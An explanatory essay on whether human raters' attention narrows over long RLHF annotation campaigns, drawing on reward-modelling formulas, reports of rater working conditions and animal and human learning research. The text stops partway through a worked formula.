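# How raters' attention to AI responses may narrow over long annotation campaigns

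## How ratings become a reward signal, and what long campaigns are like

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' responses. Most commonly, a rater reads a user's prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. Developers collect many records of these choices, called preference labels, and train their models on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an annotation campaign, the same raters judge many responses over days, weeks or months.

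At her hundredth comparison in a campaign, a rater might read both responses to the end, look up a date that seems wrong, check that each response covers the whole question, and pick the first. At her five-thousandth, she might see a similar pair, look at the length and headings, and pick the first. The hypothesis is that the later label, though identical, may rest on fewer response features, which are properties on which responses can differ, such as length, layout, tone or factual accuracy.

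This rater is hypothetical. Researchers have mostly not measured whether real raters change in this way, and much of the reason to expect that they do comes from research on how animals and people learn what to attend to.

### From a label to a trained model

Raters often grade how much better one response is than the other. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. It ran from one response being far better to the other being far better, with no option for a tie. Lambert adds that almost all developers then reduce these grades to a winner and a loser.

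Developers next fit a reward model to the labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a rater picks A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

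P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible across the whole dataset.

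Developers then use the scores to train the policy, the AI model that users will talk to. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, so the signal still comes from the labels.

A label records which response the rater preferred, but not why. If one rater picks response A for its accuracy and another picks it for its bullet points, the reward model receives two identical data points. Only patterns across thousands of pairs can indicate which features raters tend to prefer. According to Lambert, a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and the design of the interface. The standard formula also assumes that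 each response's score is the same for every rater throughout the campaign. Lambert rejects that assumption because preferences "drift during and after labeling". If raters stopped checking a feature halfway through a campaign, the fitted score would blend their early and late habits.

### What people still judge

Human labels are no longer the only source of the reward signal. Software can check a response without a rater when a maths problem has a known answer or a program has tests. Software can also build preference pairs. In Lambert's example, a model receives the same request with and without an instruction to write in lower case, and the response written under the instruction counts as the winner. Some of the signal also comes from AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses.

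That leaves people to judge questions with no checkable answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, and faults that are hard to write a test for, such as flattery. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on internal documents, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

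Some of the human work has shifted from comparing responses to writing rubrics, which are scoring guides for responses. Contractors write them, and companies use them both to teach models and to evaluate them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The person who writes a rubric explicitly chooses which features to score. If that person's attention had narrowed, a reviewer could spot what the rubric left out. But the omission would also affect more responses, since an AI judge can apply one rubric to a great many of them.

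Other ratings may never enter training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a statement Google gave the Guardian, which says that raters' work helps to measure its systems but does not "directly impact our algorithms or models". In a separate statement, reported by Android Authority, Google says that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings serve as an aggregate measure. Google denies only a direct effect, and a measurement that decides which version of a model ships also shapes the product. But by Google's account, these ratings are not used as labels to train a reward model. Press reports seldom make clear which kind of work a given rater was doing.

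### Who the raters are, and how long they stay

The size of the workforce is not public. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers for Google alone, and *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand. Many raters work outside the United States. GIZ (2026), a report from the German development agency, covers data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa.

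The fullest figures on American workers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The sample also mixes raters of chatbot responses with search raters, content writers and others. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week.

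Experts can earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour or more for expert work, but describes it as no more secure than lower-paid work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that one staffing platform, Mercor, places tens of thousands of professionals, including doctors and lawyers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

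In the union survey, the median worker had been with the current employer for a year, and 21% had stayed more than three years. They may not have done the same task throughout, because an employer can move people between tasks. One worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had become skilled at judging responses for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance. Then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does something different every day.

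Individual projects vary just as widely in length. In Musen, a Meta project staffed through Mercor, contractors judged which of two models had done better. One contractor told Business Insider in November 2025 that the project had run for several months, with frequent pauses and restarts. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, it involved thousands of workers, and when it ended that month, Mercor offered them a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Futurism reported on a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months. At the other extreme, Longreads (2026) published a screenwriter's account of being hired and dismissed by four platforms on seven projects between February and April 2026.

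One worker in the union survey had five minutes per task. At that pace, and at the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week, a rater would complete roughly 350 comparisons a week. She would pass her hundredth in the first week and her five-thousandth after a little over three months. At 15 minutes per task, reaching the five-thousandth would take about ten months. Some raters clearly work that long, but nobody has published how many spend that time on one unchanged kind of comparison. Any narrowing that needs months of the same task could affect only raters who spend that long on it.

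The task may also change during a long campaign. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, in which the work arrives in batches. The goals and methods settle during the first of these, and the buyer discards much of that early data. A fact-checker in the union survey complained that the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession.

### Time limits, checks and feedback

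Of the workers' complaints, time pressure bears most directly on attention. Among surveyed workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described five-minute tasks that involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback. On some projects, a task expired if it ran over its maximum time, and the worker wasn't paid for it.

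The clearest case of change within one campaign concerns a GlobalLogic rater who worked on successive versions of Google's Gemini. The Guardian told her story in September 2025, and Casilli (2025) reproduced the passage in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Six months in, her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. She presumably had to cut back on some part of this work, but the story does not establish which part, and nobody compared her labels from before and after the change.

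An employer's instructions can also narrow what raters judge. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised responses when they lacked the expertise to judge them. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows that instruction leaves some of the content unjudged from the first day, without having learned to ignore it.

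Employers check raters' work mainly by having other contractors review it and by testing raters with quality-control tasks. A worker at the vendor Telus said his employer scored raters on such tasks every week. A quality-control task that is a comparison with an answer fixed in advance is called a gold item, and raters may also learn from it what to pay attention to.

Workers learn little from either kind of check. Of those surveyed, 14% called the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. Some never heard why a task was rejected. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy against written guidance that did not cover the range of responses she saw. Expert raters report something similar. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which Longreads excerpted, mentions each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity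 metrics".

Reviewers sometimes withhold explanations from raters as a matter of policy. According to the OpenAI project documents that Cox obtained, reviewers who suspect a rater of using AI must not reveal why, since raters could then hide it better. Very fast work is one sign reviewers look for.

Some labels in these campaigns don't reflect the rater's honest judgement. OpenAI's contractors lose their jobs for letting AI do the rating, and a person who had trained models for several companies told Cox they had paid "zero attention" and chosen at random, or deliberately picked the worse response. Raters like these could cause labels to change over a campaign.

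### Attention, preference and drift

Attention here means what a rater looks at and uses to choose between responses, and preference means what the rater values. Either can change without the other. One rater may believe that accuracy matters most and still stop looking up claims, because the timer is short or because her last two hundred lookups found nothing wrong. Another may look up every claim but gradually decide that small errors are forgivable.

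In both cases accuracy loses decision weight, which is how strongly a difference in one feature moves a rater's choice, estimated from the choices themselves. A simple version of the estimate replaces the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and each w is the weight the rater gives that feature. Suppose she checks accuracy in a share *a* of her comparisons and gives it importance *v* when she does. Her average weight on accuracy is then roughly *a* times *v*. A rater who checks one pair in four at full importance therefore gives accuracy about the same average weight as one who checks every pair at a quarter of that importance. Whoever runs the campaign can't distinguish these two raters from an ordinary set of labels, but needs to respond to them differently. A reminder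 that accuracy matters could change the mind of a rater who has come to forgive errors, but a rater who has stopped checking for them already agrees that accuracy matters.

Drift is any systematic change over time in how a rater judges. Narrowing is the kind of drift in which a few features keep or gain weight in the rater's decisions while others lose it. A rater who grows harsher, and gives threes where she used to give fours, has drifted without narrowing. A rater who learns the subject and starts to catch errors she missed in her first week has also drifted, but her judgement has widened. Narrowing doesn't always make ratings worse. If the responses in a campaign never differ in spelling, a rater can stop checking it without making her ratings less accurate, until a batch arrives in which spelling does differ.

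To observe any of this in a real campaign, a researcher would need each rater's choices in order, linked by a stable identifier, along with the responses. Very little of this data is public. Few open models come with human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Contracts often forbid buyers to release the data, and raters are bound by non-disclosure agreements. Labs normally keep their labelling instructions private, though OpenAI published a set of instructions in 2022 and later deleted it. The union survey and the press reports record conditions in the workers' own words, but none of them tracked a rater's choices from the first week to the last. The companies' private records of task times, weekly quality scores and reviewers' verdicts would come much closer to doing that.

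## How learning changes what animals and people attend to

Most of the evidence for expecting raters' attention to narrow comes from experiments with pigeons, rats, children and student volunteers. In a typical experiment, the subject encounters one or more cues, which are stimuli or features that may signal what comes next, followed by an outcome such as food, an electric shock or the word "Correct". The experimenter controls how well each cue predicts the outcome, then measures what the subject looks at or how quickly it learns something new about each cue.

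### One task, different features

In *Attention in the pigeon* (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds trained two birds to peck a key for food. Pecking produced food when the key showed a white triangle on a red background, but never when it showed a white circle on a green one. Both birds learned the difference. Reynolds then showed them the shapes and colours separately. One bird pecked at the red key and largely ignored the triangle, while the other did the reverse. Each bird had come to rely on one part of the display, and its pecking during training did not show which part.

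In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) found the same kind of difference among six pigeons. The birds sorted rings of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always matched the category, and each of the other four matched it in three displays out of four. Since three of those four matched in any one display, a bird could also succeed without using the circle that always matched. All six birds reached 90% accuracy on both categories, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36.

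To find out how the birds did it, the researchers added displays in which some circles were missing or pointed to opposite categories. From each bird's choices they estimated how much weight it gave to each circle. The weights, w₁ to w₅, add up to 1, and a quantity called entropy summarises how widely they spread:

H = −(w₁ log w₁ + … + w₅ log w₅) / log 5

Entropy is 0 when a bird puts all its weight on one circle, 0.43 when it splits the weight evenly between two, and 1 when it weighs all five equally. One pigeon ended at 0 and another at 0.22, but the other four ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. Their accuracy on ordinary displays would not have shown how they spread their weight.

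### Mackintosh's model

In 1975 the British psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals learn to attend to the cues that best predict an outcome and to ignore the rest. His model has two changing numbers for each cue. Associative strength, V, is how strongly the cue leads the animal to expect the outcome. Attention, α, sets how quickly V can change. After each trial, the strength of a cue A changes by

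ΔV_A = S × α_A × (λ − V_A)

Here λ is the size of the outcome (0 if there is no outcome), and S is a fixed learning rate. The term in brackets is the cue's own error, the difference between the actual outcome and what that cue alone predicted.

Changes in attention depend on a comparison. If A's error, ignoring its sign, is smaller than the error of the other cues present, attention to A rises. If A's error is equal or larger, attention to A falls. Mackintosh did not specify by how much. Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Attention and associative learning in humans*, use the simplest formula that fits his principle, and a software guide, *The mathematics behind MAC1975*, has one of the same form:

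Δα_A = θ × (|λ − V_X| − |λ − V_A|)

V_X is the combined strength of the other cues, and θ is a second fixed rate. Le Pelley and colleagues also keep α between 0.1 and 1.

An example shows how the two equations work together. Suppose a light and a tone come on together and food follows, but on every second trial the tone comes on alone and no food follows. The light predicts food perfectly, while the tone is irrelevant because it comes on on every trial. Food has a size of 1, S and θ are both 0.5, and each cue starts with a strength of 0 and attention of 0.5. The table gives the values after each trial.

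| Trial | Cues | Outcome | V, light | V, tone | α, light | α, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Light and tone | Food | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Tone | None | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Light and tone | Food | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 4 | Tone | None | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Light and tone | Food | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
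| 6 | Tone | None | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Light and tone | Food | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Tone | None | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

On trial 1 neither cue predicts anything, so each has an error of 1 and gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Their errors are equal, so the formula leaves attention unchanged. (Mackintosh's own rule would lower it after a tie.) On trial 2 the tone comes on alone, and the animal partly expects food, but none arrives. The tone's error is 0.25. With no other cue present, V_X is 0, which matches the absence of food, so attention to the tone falls by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

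By trial 3 the light has a smaller error than the tone, 0.75 compared with 0.81, and attention to the light starts to rise. Attention to the tone reaches its minimum on trial 5. If the trials continue, attention to the light reaches its maximum on trial 11. Other values of S and θ would mainly change how quickly attention shifts.

The gap in attention matters most when conditions change. Suppose water replaces food, and both cues now come on before it every time. On the first trial, the light's link to water grows by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the tone's by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. The tone now predicts water as well as the light does, but the animal learns about it a tenth as fast. Psychologists call this effect learned predictiveness. Animals and people pay more attention to cues that reliably predicted outcomes in the past, and they learn new things about those cues faster.

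A cue can also lose attention even if it is always right. Chao, McGregor and Sanderson (2020), in *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning*, work through a case in which two cues always come before the outcome, but one starts with more attention. Its association with the outcome strengthens faster, so it soon predicts the outcome with less error. Attention to it then rises further, while attention to the other cue falls, even though both are equally reliable.

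### Tests with children and adults

The simplest test of the model is to make a cue useless for a while and then useful. In an experiment from 2000 that Le Pelley and colleagues describe, people predicted whether a rabbit would appear under a magician's hat. Some first went through a phase in which a red or green balloon appeared at random. When the colour later began to predict the rabbit, this group took longer to notice than people who had never seen the balloons. They may have learned to ignore the colour, but the delay could also be because the balloons were no longer new to them, or because over the whole experiment they had many times seen each colour fail to predict the rabbit.

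Peter Eimas had avoided both problems in a 1966 experiment with children. On each trial a child saw two objects, either a red circle and a green star or a red star and a green circle, and looked for a chip behind one of them. For some children the object's colour showed where the chip was, and for others its shape did. Eimas then introduced new colours (blue and yellow) and new shapes (a triangle and a diamond), and colour now showed every child where the chip was. Children who had relied on colour learned the new task faster than those who had relied on shape.

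Psychologists call the easier change an intradimensional shift, because the useful dimension stays the same, and the harder one an extradimensional shift. All the colours and shapes in the second game were new to the children, so remembering particular objects could not have helped.

The result doesn't show whether the children had learned to notice the useful dimension or to disregard the useless one. Later studies support both explanations, and Le Pelley and colleagues doubt that this kind of experiment can settle the question. The difference would matter for raters because someone who has learned to notice headings may still check facts, while someone who has learned to disregard factual details probably won't.

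In a 2003 experiment, Le Pelley and McLaren kept the cues the same but changed the outcomes. Participants read which foods a fictitious Mr X had eaten, predicted his allergic reaction, and were told the right answer after each guess. Some foods, such as apple, always led to the same reaction, either sweating or dizziness. Others, such as banana, led to each reaction equally often. Participants then made predictions for Mr Y, who ate the same foods but suffered from nausea or itching. Each of his meals combined a food that had been informative for Mr X with one that had not, and both foods now predicted his reaction perfectly. Participants still learned more about the previously informative foods, such as apple, than about the others, such as banana.

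Speed of learning is an indirect measure of attention. Le Pelley, Beesley and Griffiths (2011), in *Overt Attention and Predictiveness in Human Contingency Learning*, tracked people's eyes during tasks of this design. *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* (Eatherington and Haselgrove, 2022) describes a version in which participants saw pairs of nonsense words and predicted which of two sounds would follow. They looked longer at the words that predicted the sound. In a second phase, every word predicted equally well, but participants still looked longer at the previously predictive words and learned faster about them.

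Some of this bias seems to be involuntary. In a 2013 experiment from the same review, participants sorted pairs of images in which only one image mattered, either a green square or a set of slanted lines. Later, the two images flashed for 150 milliseconds on opposite sides of a screen, and participants pressed a key as soon as a triangle appeared. Although the triangle was equally likely to appear on either side, people reacted faster when it appeared where the formerly useful image had been. The advantage shrank when the triangle came a second after the images, perhaps because people had time to correct themselves. Instructions can also weaken or reverse the learned bias.

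Eatherington and Haselgrove have since found a limit to learned predictiveness. In their first experiment, 18 students looked for one of two target letters and pressed a key to report which one was there. Two other letters accompanied each target. One always appeared with the same target, and the other appeared equally often with both. After 288 trials, the students knew which letters went together, but they spent no more time looking at the informative letter than at the uninformative one.

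Across three experiments, students developed a bias only when the informative letter came before the target and they had to respond before the target appeared. So knowing that two things go together may not be enough to redirect attention. Eatherington and Haselgrove propose that attention depends more on the link between a cue and the response the task requires than on the link between a cue and an outcome. If they are right, the choice a rater makes on every comparison could train her attention.

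### When surprise draws attention

The evidence for Mackintosh's rule is less consistent in animals. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, reviewed experiments on whether attention rises to the best available predictor and called the findings contradictory. Experiments with the kind of shift Eimas used generally support the rule, but some conditioning experiments don't.

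One of the awkward findings for Mackintosh's rule came from John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall. They trained rats with a tone that came before a weak shock, then made the shock stronger. Other rats got a light instead of the tone in the first stage, so the tone was new to them as a signal in the second. The rats that already knew the tone learned more slowly about the stronger shock. Under Mackintosh's rule they should have learned faster, because the tone had been the best predictor of the weak shock and should have gained attention.

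Pearce and Hall (1980) therefore proposed nearly the opposite rule. They reasoned that an animal can only process so much at once and gains little by studying a cue whose consequences it already knows. On their model, attention to a cue on trial n equals the size of the surprise on the trial before:

αₙ = |λₙ₋₁ − ΣVₙ₋₁|

ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and the cue's strength then increases by S × α × λ. If a cue always comes before an outcome of size 1 and its strength has reached 0.9, the animal's attention to it on the next trial is 0.1. If the outcome follows a cue half the time and the cue's net strength settles at 0.5, the animal's prediction is off by 0.5 whether or not the outcome occurs, so attention stays at 0.5 for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

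Pearce and Hall tested an odd consequence of this rule. Showing the rats the tone without a shock should teach them that the tone is harmless, but it should also surprise them, and so help them learn about a stronger shock afterwards. They gave one group just two such trials between the stages, and those rats learned about the stronger shock as readily as rats that had trained with the light.

Le Pelley and colleagues reviewed 143 articles on the two rules and found abundant evidence in people for Mackintosh's rule, but much less for Pearce and Hall's, in which surprise drives attention. Brain scans show activity that tracks the size of people's prediction errors, but on its own this is weak evidence about attention, because the activity could reflect something else, such as frustration. Several teams found that models with surprise-driven attention fitted people's learning better than models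 with fixed attention, but they did not test a model with Mackintosh's rule.

The behavioural results were hard to repeat. In 2011 Griffiths, Johnson and Mitchell reproduced the effect of the surprising trials in people, using an allergy task, but their later attempts gave mixed results. In 2008 Hogarth and colleagues found that people looked most at a cue that was followed by a loud noise half the time. Two years later, Austin and Duka used almost the same design and found that people looked most at the cue that was always followed by the noise.

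The later experiments by Chao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that uncertainty affects attention. Participants played soldiers who predicted events, such as an attack or a retreat, from pairs of national flags. Some flags always led to the same event, while others came in pairs that led to either of two events at random. In a second stage, the events changed, and each new pair combined a formerly reliable flag with a formerly random one. Both flags now predicted the new event perfectly.

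When the first stage included four random flags, participants learned more in the second stage about the random flags than about the reliable ones. When it included eight, they learned more about the reliable flags. The researchers then assigned 48 people to one condition or the other and found the same reversal.

Chao and colleagues suggest that people explore what they don't understand as long as the task is manageable, and fall back on what works when too much is uncertain. Another explanation they offer is that people who often meet uncertainty come to expect it, so it no longer surprises them. They don't claim to have found the exact point at which people switch from exploring to relying on what works. In one experiment they enlarged the task with extra pairs that each contained a reliable flag, and participants then showed no clear preference either way.

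Their results also count against part of Pearce and Hall's rule. Some flags predicted nothing individually, but each pair of them always led to the same event. Under that rule, attention to these flags should fade once participants know the pairs, because little about them is still surprising. Participants instead treated them like the random flags, learning more about them in the easier task and less in the harder one. Attention seems to depend on how well each cue has predicted events by itself, even when the combination is what predicts them. Length and accuracy can combine in this way in an AI response, since extra detail improves an answer when it is true and makes it worse when it is false.

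These experiments were small, mostly with 21 to 32 people, and one close replication of the uncertainty effect just missed statistical significance. They measured how quickly people learned, so they can't show where people looked. On balance, the human evidence still supports the review's conclusion, but it is no longer safe to assume that people simply stop attending to uncertain cues.

The two rules may also apply to different aspects of attention, with uncertainty affecting how much attention people give to a task and predictiveness affecting how they divide it. In a 2015 study, Beesley and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked at pairs of cues, the better of which predicted the outcome either every time or only 67% of the time. People spent more of each trial looking at the cues when the outcome was harder to predict, but within each pair they still looked more at the better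 predictor.

### When more is at stake

People go on attending more to cues for larger rewards, an effect that Le Pelley and colleagues call learned value. Mackintosh's rule does not predict this. Under the rule, a larger reward only speeds up early learning, so a cue that reliably predicts a ten-cent reward should end up with the same attention as one that reliably predicts one cent.

In a 2011 experiment by Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, participants searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours. One colour usually earned them 5 cents and the other 1 cent. Later they searched for an odd shape, such as a diamond among circles, and colour was irrelevant to the task. They were slower when one of the other shapes had the 5-cent colour.

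This alone doesn't prove that money caused the distraction, because participants had spent the whole first phase looking for that colour. Later studies compared the two colours after participants had searched for both equally often, and the high-value colour distracted them more. In one follow-up, the effect of training lasted for months. Colours that signalled large losses or painful shocks also drew attention, so the stakes seem to matter more than whether the outcome is pleasant.

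People attend to cues that signal large rewards even when doing so costs them money. In a 2015 experiment by Le Pelley, Pearson, Griffiths and Beesley, a coloured circle signalled how much a trial was worth, but participants had to look at a diamond to collect the reward and lost it if they looked at the circle. They looked at the circle more often when it signalled a large reward, so they lost large rewards more often than small ones. They still did this after long practice.

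To account for this, Le Pelley and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, in which attention equals associative strength:

α_A = |V_A|

Strength stops growing when V equals λ, the size of the outcome. If a large reward has a size of 1 and a small one 0.2, attention settles at 1 for the cue that predicts the large reward and 0.2 for the other, and the difference never fades. Irrelevant cues still get less attention than predictive ones, because they usually end up with weaker associations. The one exception the authors know of is that, after certain kinds of training, people attend more to a cue for a rare outcome than to a cue for a common one, even though they have learned the second cue at least as well.

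### What the models imply for a rater

None of these experiments involved raters, so applying them to annotation campaigns is an inference. For a rater, the cues are the differences between two responses, such as in length, layout or accuracy. The outcome is less obvious, because she seldom learns which response was better. We assume for now that she gets some outcome to learn from, such as a reviewer's verdict or the result of a gold item.

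Under Mackintosh's model, a rater's attention would shift early and then settle, so she would attend to much the same features in her five-thousandth comparison as in her thousandth. If the longer response usually turned out to be the approved one, she would soon attend to length and largely stop checking features that predicted the verdict less well. This would become a problem if the task changed. For example, if a new version of the AI model began to make subtle errors in its long answers, she would be slow to learn that accuracy now mattered. Her attention might also narrow differently on different kinds of work, since people can learn that a cue is informative in one setting and useless in another.

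In Pearce and Hall's model, by contrast, the rater's attention to all features would decline together as the verdicts became predictable. She would read everything less carefully without favouring length over accuracy, so this would not count as narrowing. An unexpected rejection would restore her attention, at least for a while. If verdicts remained hard to predict, her attention would never decline much.

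Learned value would lead a rater to attend more to mistakes that have consequences for her. If she could lose her job for missing a formatting rule but faced no penalty for missing a factual error, formatting should hold more of her attention for as long as those penalties last. The experiments by Chao and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the work may also matter. A rater with one or two features she can't yet judge might explore them, while a rater with many might rely on the few she trusts.

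Most of the human experiments lasted a few hundred trials, with feedback after each one. Castro and colleagues trained pigeons for longer, closer to the length of a campaign, and the slowest bird needed well over 4,000 trials. Not all the birds narrowed their attention. One bird's entropy fell from 0.72 at its first test to 0.22 at the end, but another's rose from 0.42 to 0.70. A third began by relying entirely on one of the unreliable circles and later spread its attention over several. If raters vary as much, the average for a whole campaign could stay flat while some raters narrow their attention and others widen it.

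## What teaches attention when raters are rarely told the right answer

In most learning experiments, people find out within a second or two whether they were right. Raters usually submit a comparison and get the next one without any feedback. Models such as Mackintosh's describe learning from outcomes, so they can apply to raters only if something else serves as feedback.

Several kinds of feedback could teach a rater what to attend to. An employer may tell her whether she passed a gold item, or pay a bonus when she agrees with others who saw the same pair. A reviewer can correct a comparison, perhaps days later. Pay and access to further work may depend on any of these, but often through a score that covers many comparisons. A rater who hears that her weekly quality score fell from 95% to 91% can't tell which comparisons she got wrong, let alone which feature she misjudged. The only outcomes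 that come with every comparison are the time it took and the choice she made.

Nobody appears to have measured how any of these affects what raters attend to in a real campaign. The evidence comes from students and online workers doing simpler tasks.

### Attention and the act of responding

The rater's own choice matters most if Eatherington and Haselgrove are right to link attention to responses. In their first experiment, students who saw the target and the other two letters together looked no longer at the informative letter than at the uninformative one. Because the target might have held their gaze, the researchers also included 24 trials without it, and the students looked equally at the two letters on those trials too. In both cases, the data favoured no difference over some difference by about four to one.

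The second experiment, with 52 students and 144 training trials, varied the timing and the instructions. One group again saw all three letters together. The others saw a pair of letters for two seconds, and then the target replaced them. Eighteen of these students had the standard instructions and responded about half a second after the target appeared. The researchers told the other 16 that they could press early if they thought they knew which target was coming. By the end, they were pressing about a second before it appeared.

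All three groups knew the pairings equally well, but only the early pressers came to look longer at the informative letter. On trials without a target, the data favoured a bias among the early pressers by 24 to one. For the other two groups, the data favoured no bias by two to one or less, so a small bias remains possible.

Those groups might also have formed a bias that didn't show. To check, the researchers gave 72 more students 72 trials under the conditions that had produced no bias. Everyone then moved to the version with early pressing, and for half of them the informative and uninformative letters swapped roles. A hidden bias towards the old letters should have hindered these students, but they came to look longer at the newly informative letters just as the others did. The swap did make them slower and less accurate, which confirms that they had learned the original pairs.

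Eatherington and Haselgrove explain these results by proposing that the items on the screen when a person responds compete to become linked to that response. If a student presses a key while the target is visible, she links the key mainly to the target and only weakly to the letters. If she presses before the target appears, she links the key to the informative letter and, as a result, attends to that letter.

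Eatherington and Haselgrove also point out a rival explanation. The early pressers had different instructions, so trying to predict something may redirect attention. They proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would separate the two explanations. It would show the target first and have people report it while only the letters are visible, so that they respond to the letters without predicting anything.

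Like the early pressers, a rater responds while the features are in front of her and before anyone has given the answer. Suppose she picks the longer response in nine pairs out of ten. Length then predicts her choice well, whether or not longer responses are better. If attention follows the rater's own choices, she should come to attend more to length.

The experiments didn't test whether pressing a key would be enough to teach attention if the target never appeared during training. The early pressers saw the target about a second later on almost every trial, so they learned whether they had guessed right. The experimenters also decided which letter went with which key, while a rater creates that pattern herself. If the attempt to predict is what matters, narrowing would depend on whether she sees her job as predicting what a reviewer will approve or as giving her own opinion.

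### Narrowing without a verdict

Eye-tracking studies by Mark Blair's group at Simon Fraser University in Canada come closer to a rater's situation. Blair, Watson and Meier (2009), in *Errors, efficiency, and the interplay between attention and category learning*, recorded where people looked as they learned a complex sorting task. People began to ignore the useless features only after they had mastered a category, and they continued to do so, with no errors and no feedback, until the experiment ended 72 trials later. Models in which errors drive attention predict instead that most of the change should come early, when people make the most mistakes.

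The same group found that when attention narrows depends on the task. Blair, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Category Type and Working Memory Span on Attentional Learning*, scored students' gaze from −1, for looking only at irrelevant features, to 1, for looking only at relevant ones. Students who needed one of three features averaged 0.10 before they had mastered the task and 0.87 afterwards. Students who had to combine two features went from 0.31 to 0.55. This suggests that a rater's attention may narrow late and sharply if they settle on a simple rule, but earlier and less if they weigh several features together. Both groups had feedback throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens without feedback.

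*Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization* describes another experiment, which used a task where one feature determined which of two others mattered. People's attention again kept narrowing well after they had stopped making errors.

Attention may narrow partly because people want to save effort. In a 2008 study by Matsuka and Corter, cited by Blair and colleagues, people uncovered features with a mouse and chose how many to look at based on effort as well as accuracy. Someone who feels sure of her answer sees nothing to gain from looking further. That confidence is justified in a student who has mastered the task, but a rater can feel just as sure of a rule that nobody has checked.

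*When unsupervised training benefits category learning* (Bröker, Love and Dayan, 2022) tested what happens when the rule is wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, sorted pictures of invented objects into two categories for a flat fee, regardless of their score. Each object had a body, which varied between two striking shapes, and small appendages that were easy to overlook. The appendages alone determined the category, but the body happened to match the right category for 10 of every 16 objects.

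In the main experiment, workers got feedback on the first 48 objects and none on the remaining 112. By the end, 27% of the 156 workers in the analysis were sorting by the appendages and 27% by the body, while the rest followed neither. After the feedback stopped, 60% of the appendage users got better at sorting objects whose body and appendages pointed to different categories, but 55% of the body users got worse at it. Most body users improved on objects whose body pointed to the right category, so practice made them apply the wrong rule more consistently.

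These percentages may overstate the effect because the researchers grouped workers by their scores near the end, then measured how those same scores had changed. Workers who scored well while they still had feedback were also more likely to improve later, and those who scored badly were more likely to get worse. However, early scores predicted individual changes only moderately.

Bröker and colleagues reproduced the pattern with models that learn from their own guesses. Without feedback, such a model treats its best guess as the right answer. A stripped-down version shows what this could do to a rater's decision weights. Suppose she gives length a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 0.3, and sees a pair in which A is longer and B is more accurate. Code the differences as +1 for length and −1 for accuracy. Her weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so she picks A. Each weight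 then changes by

Δw = 0.1 × (answer − weighted sum) × d

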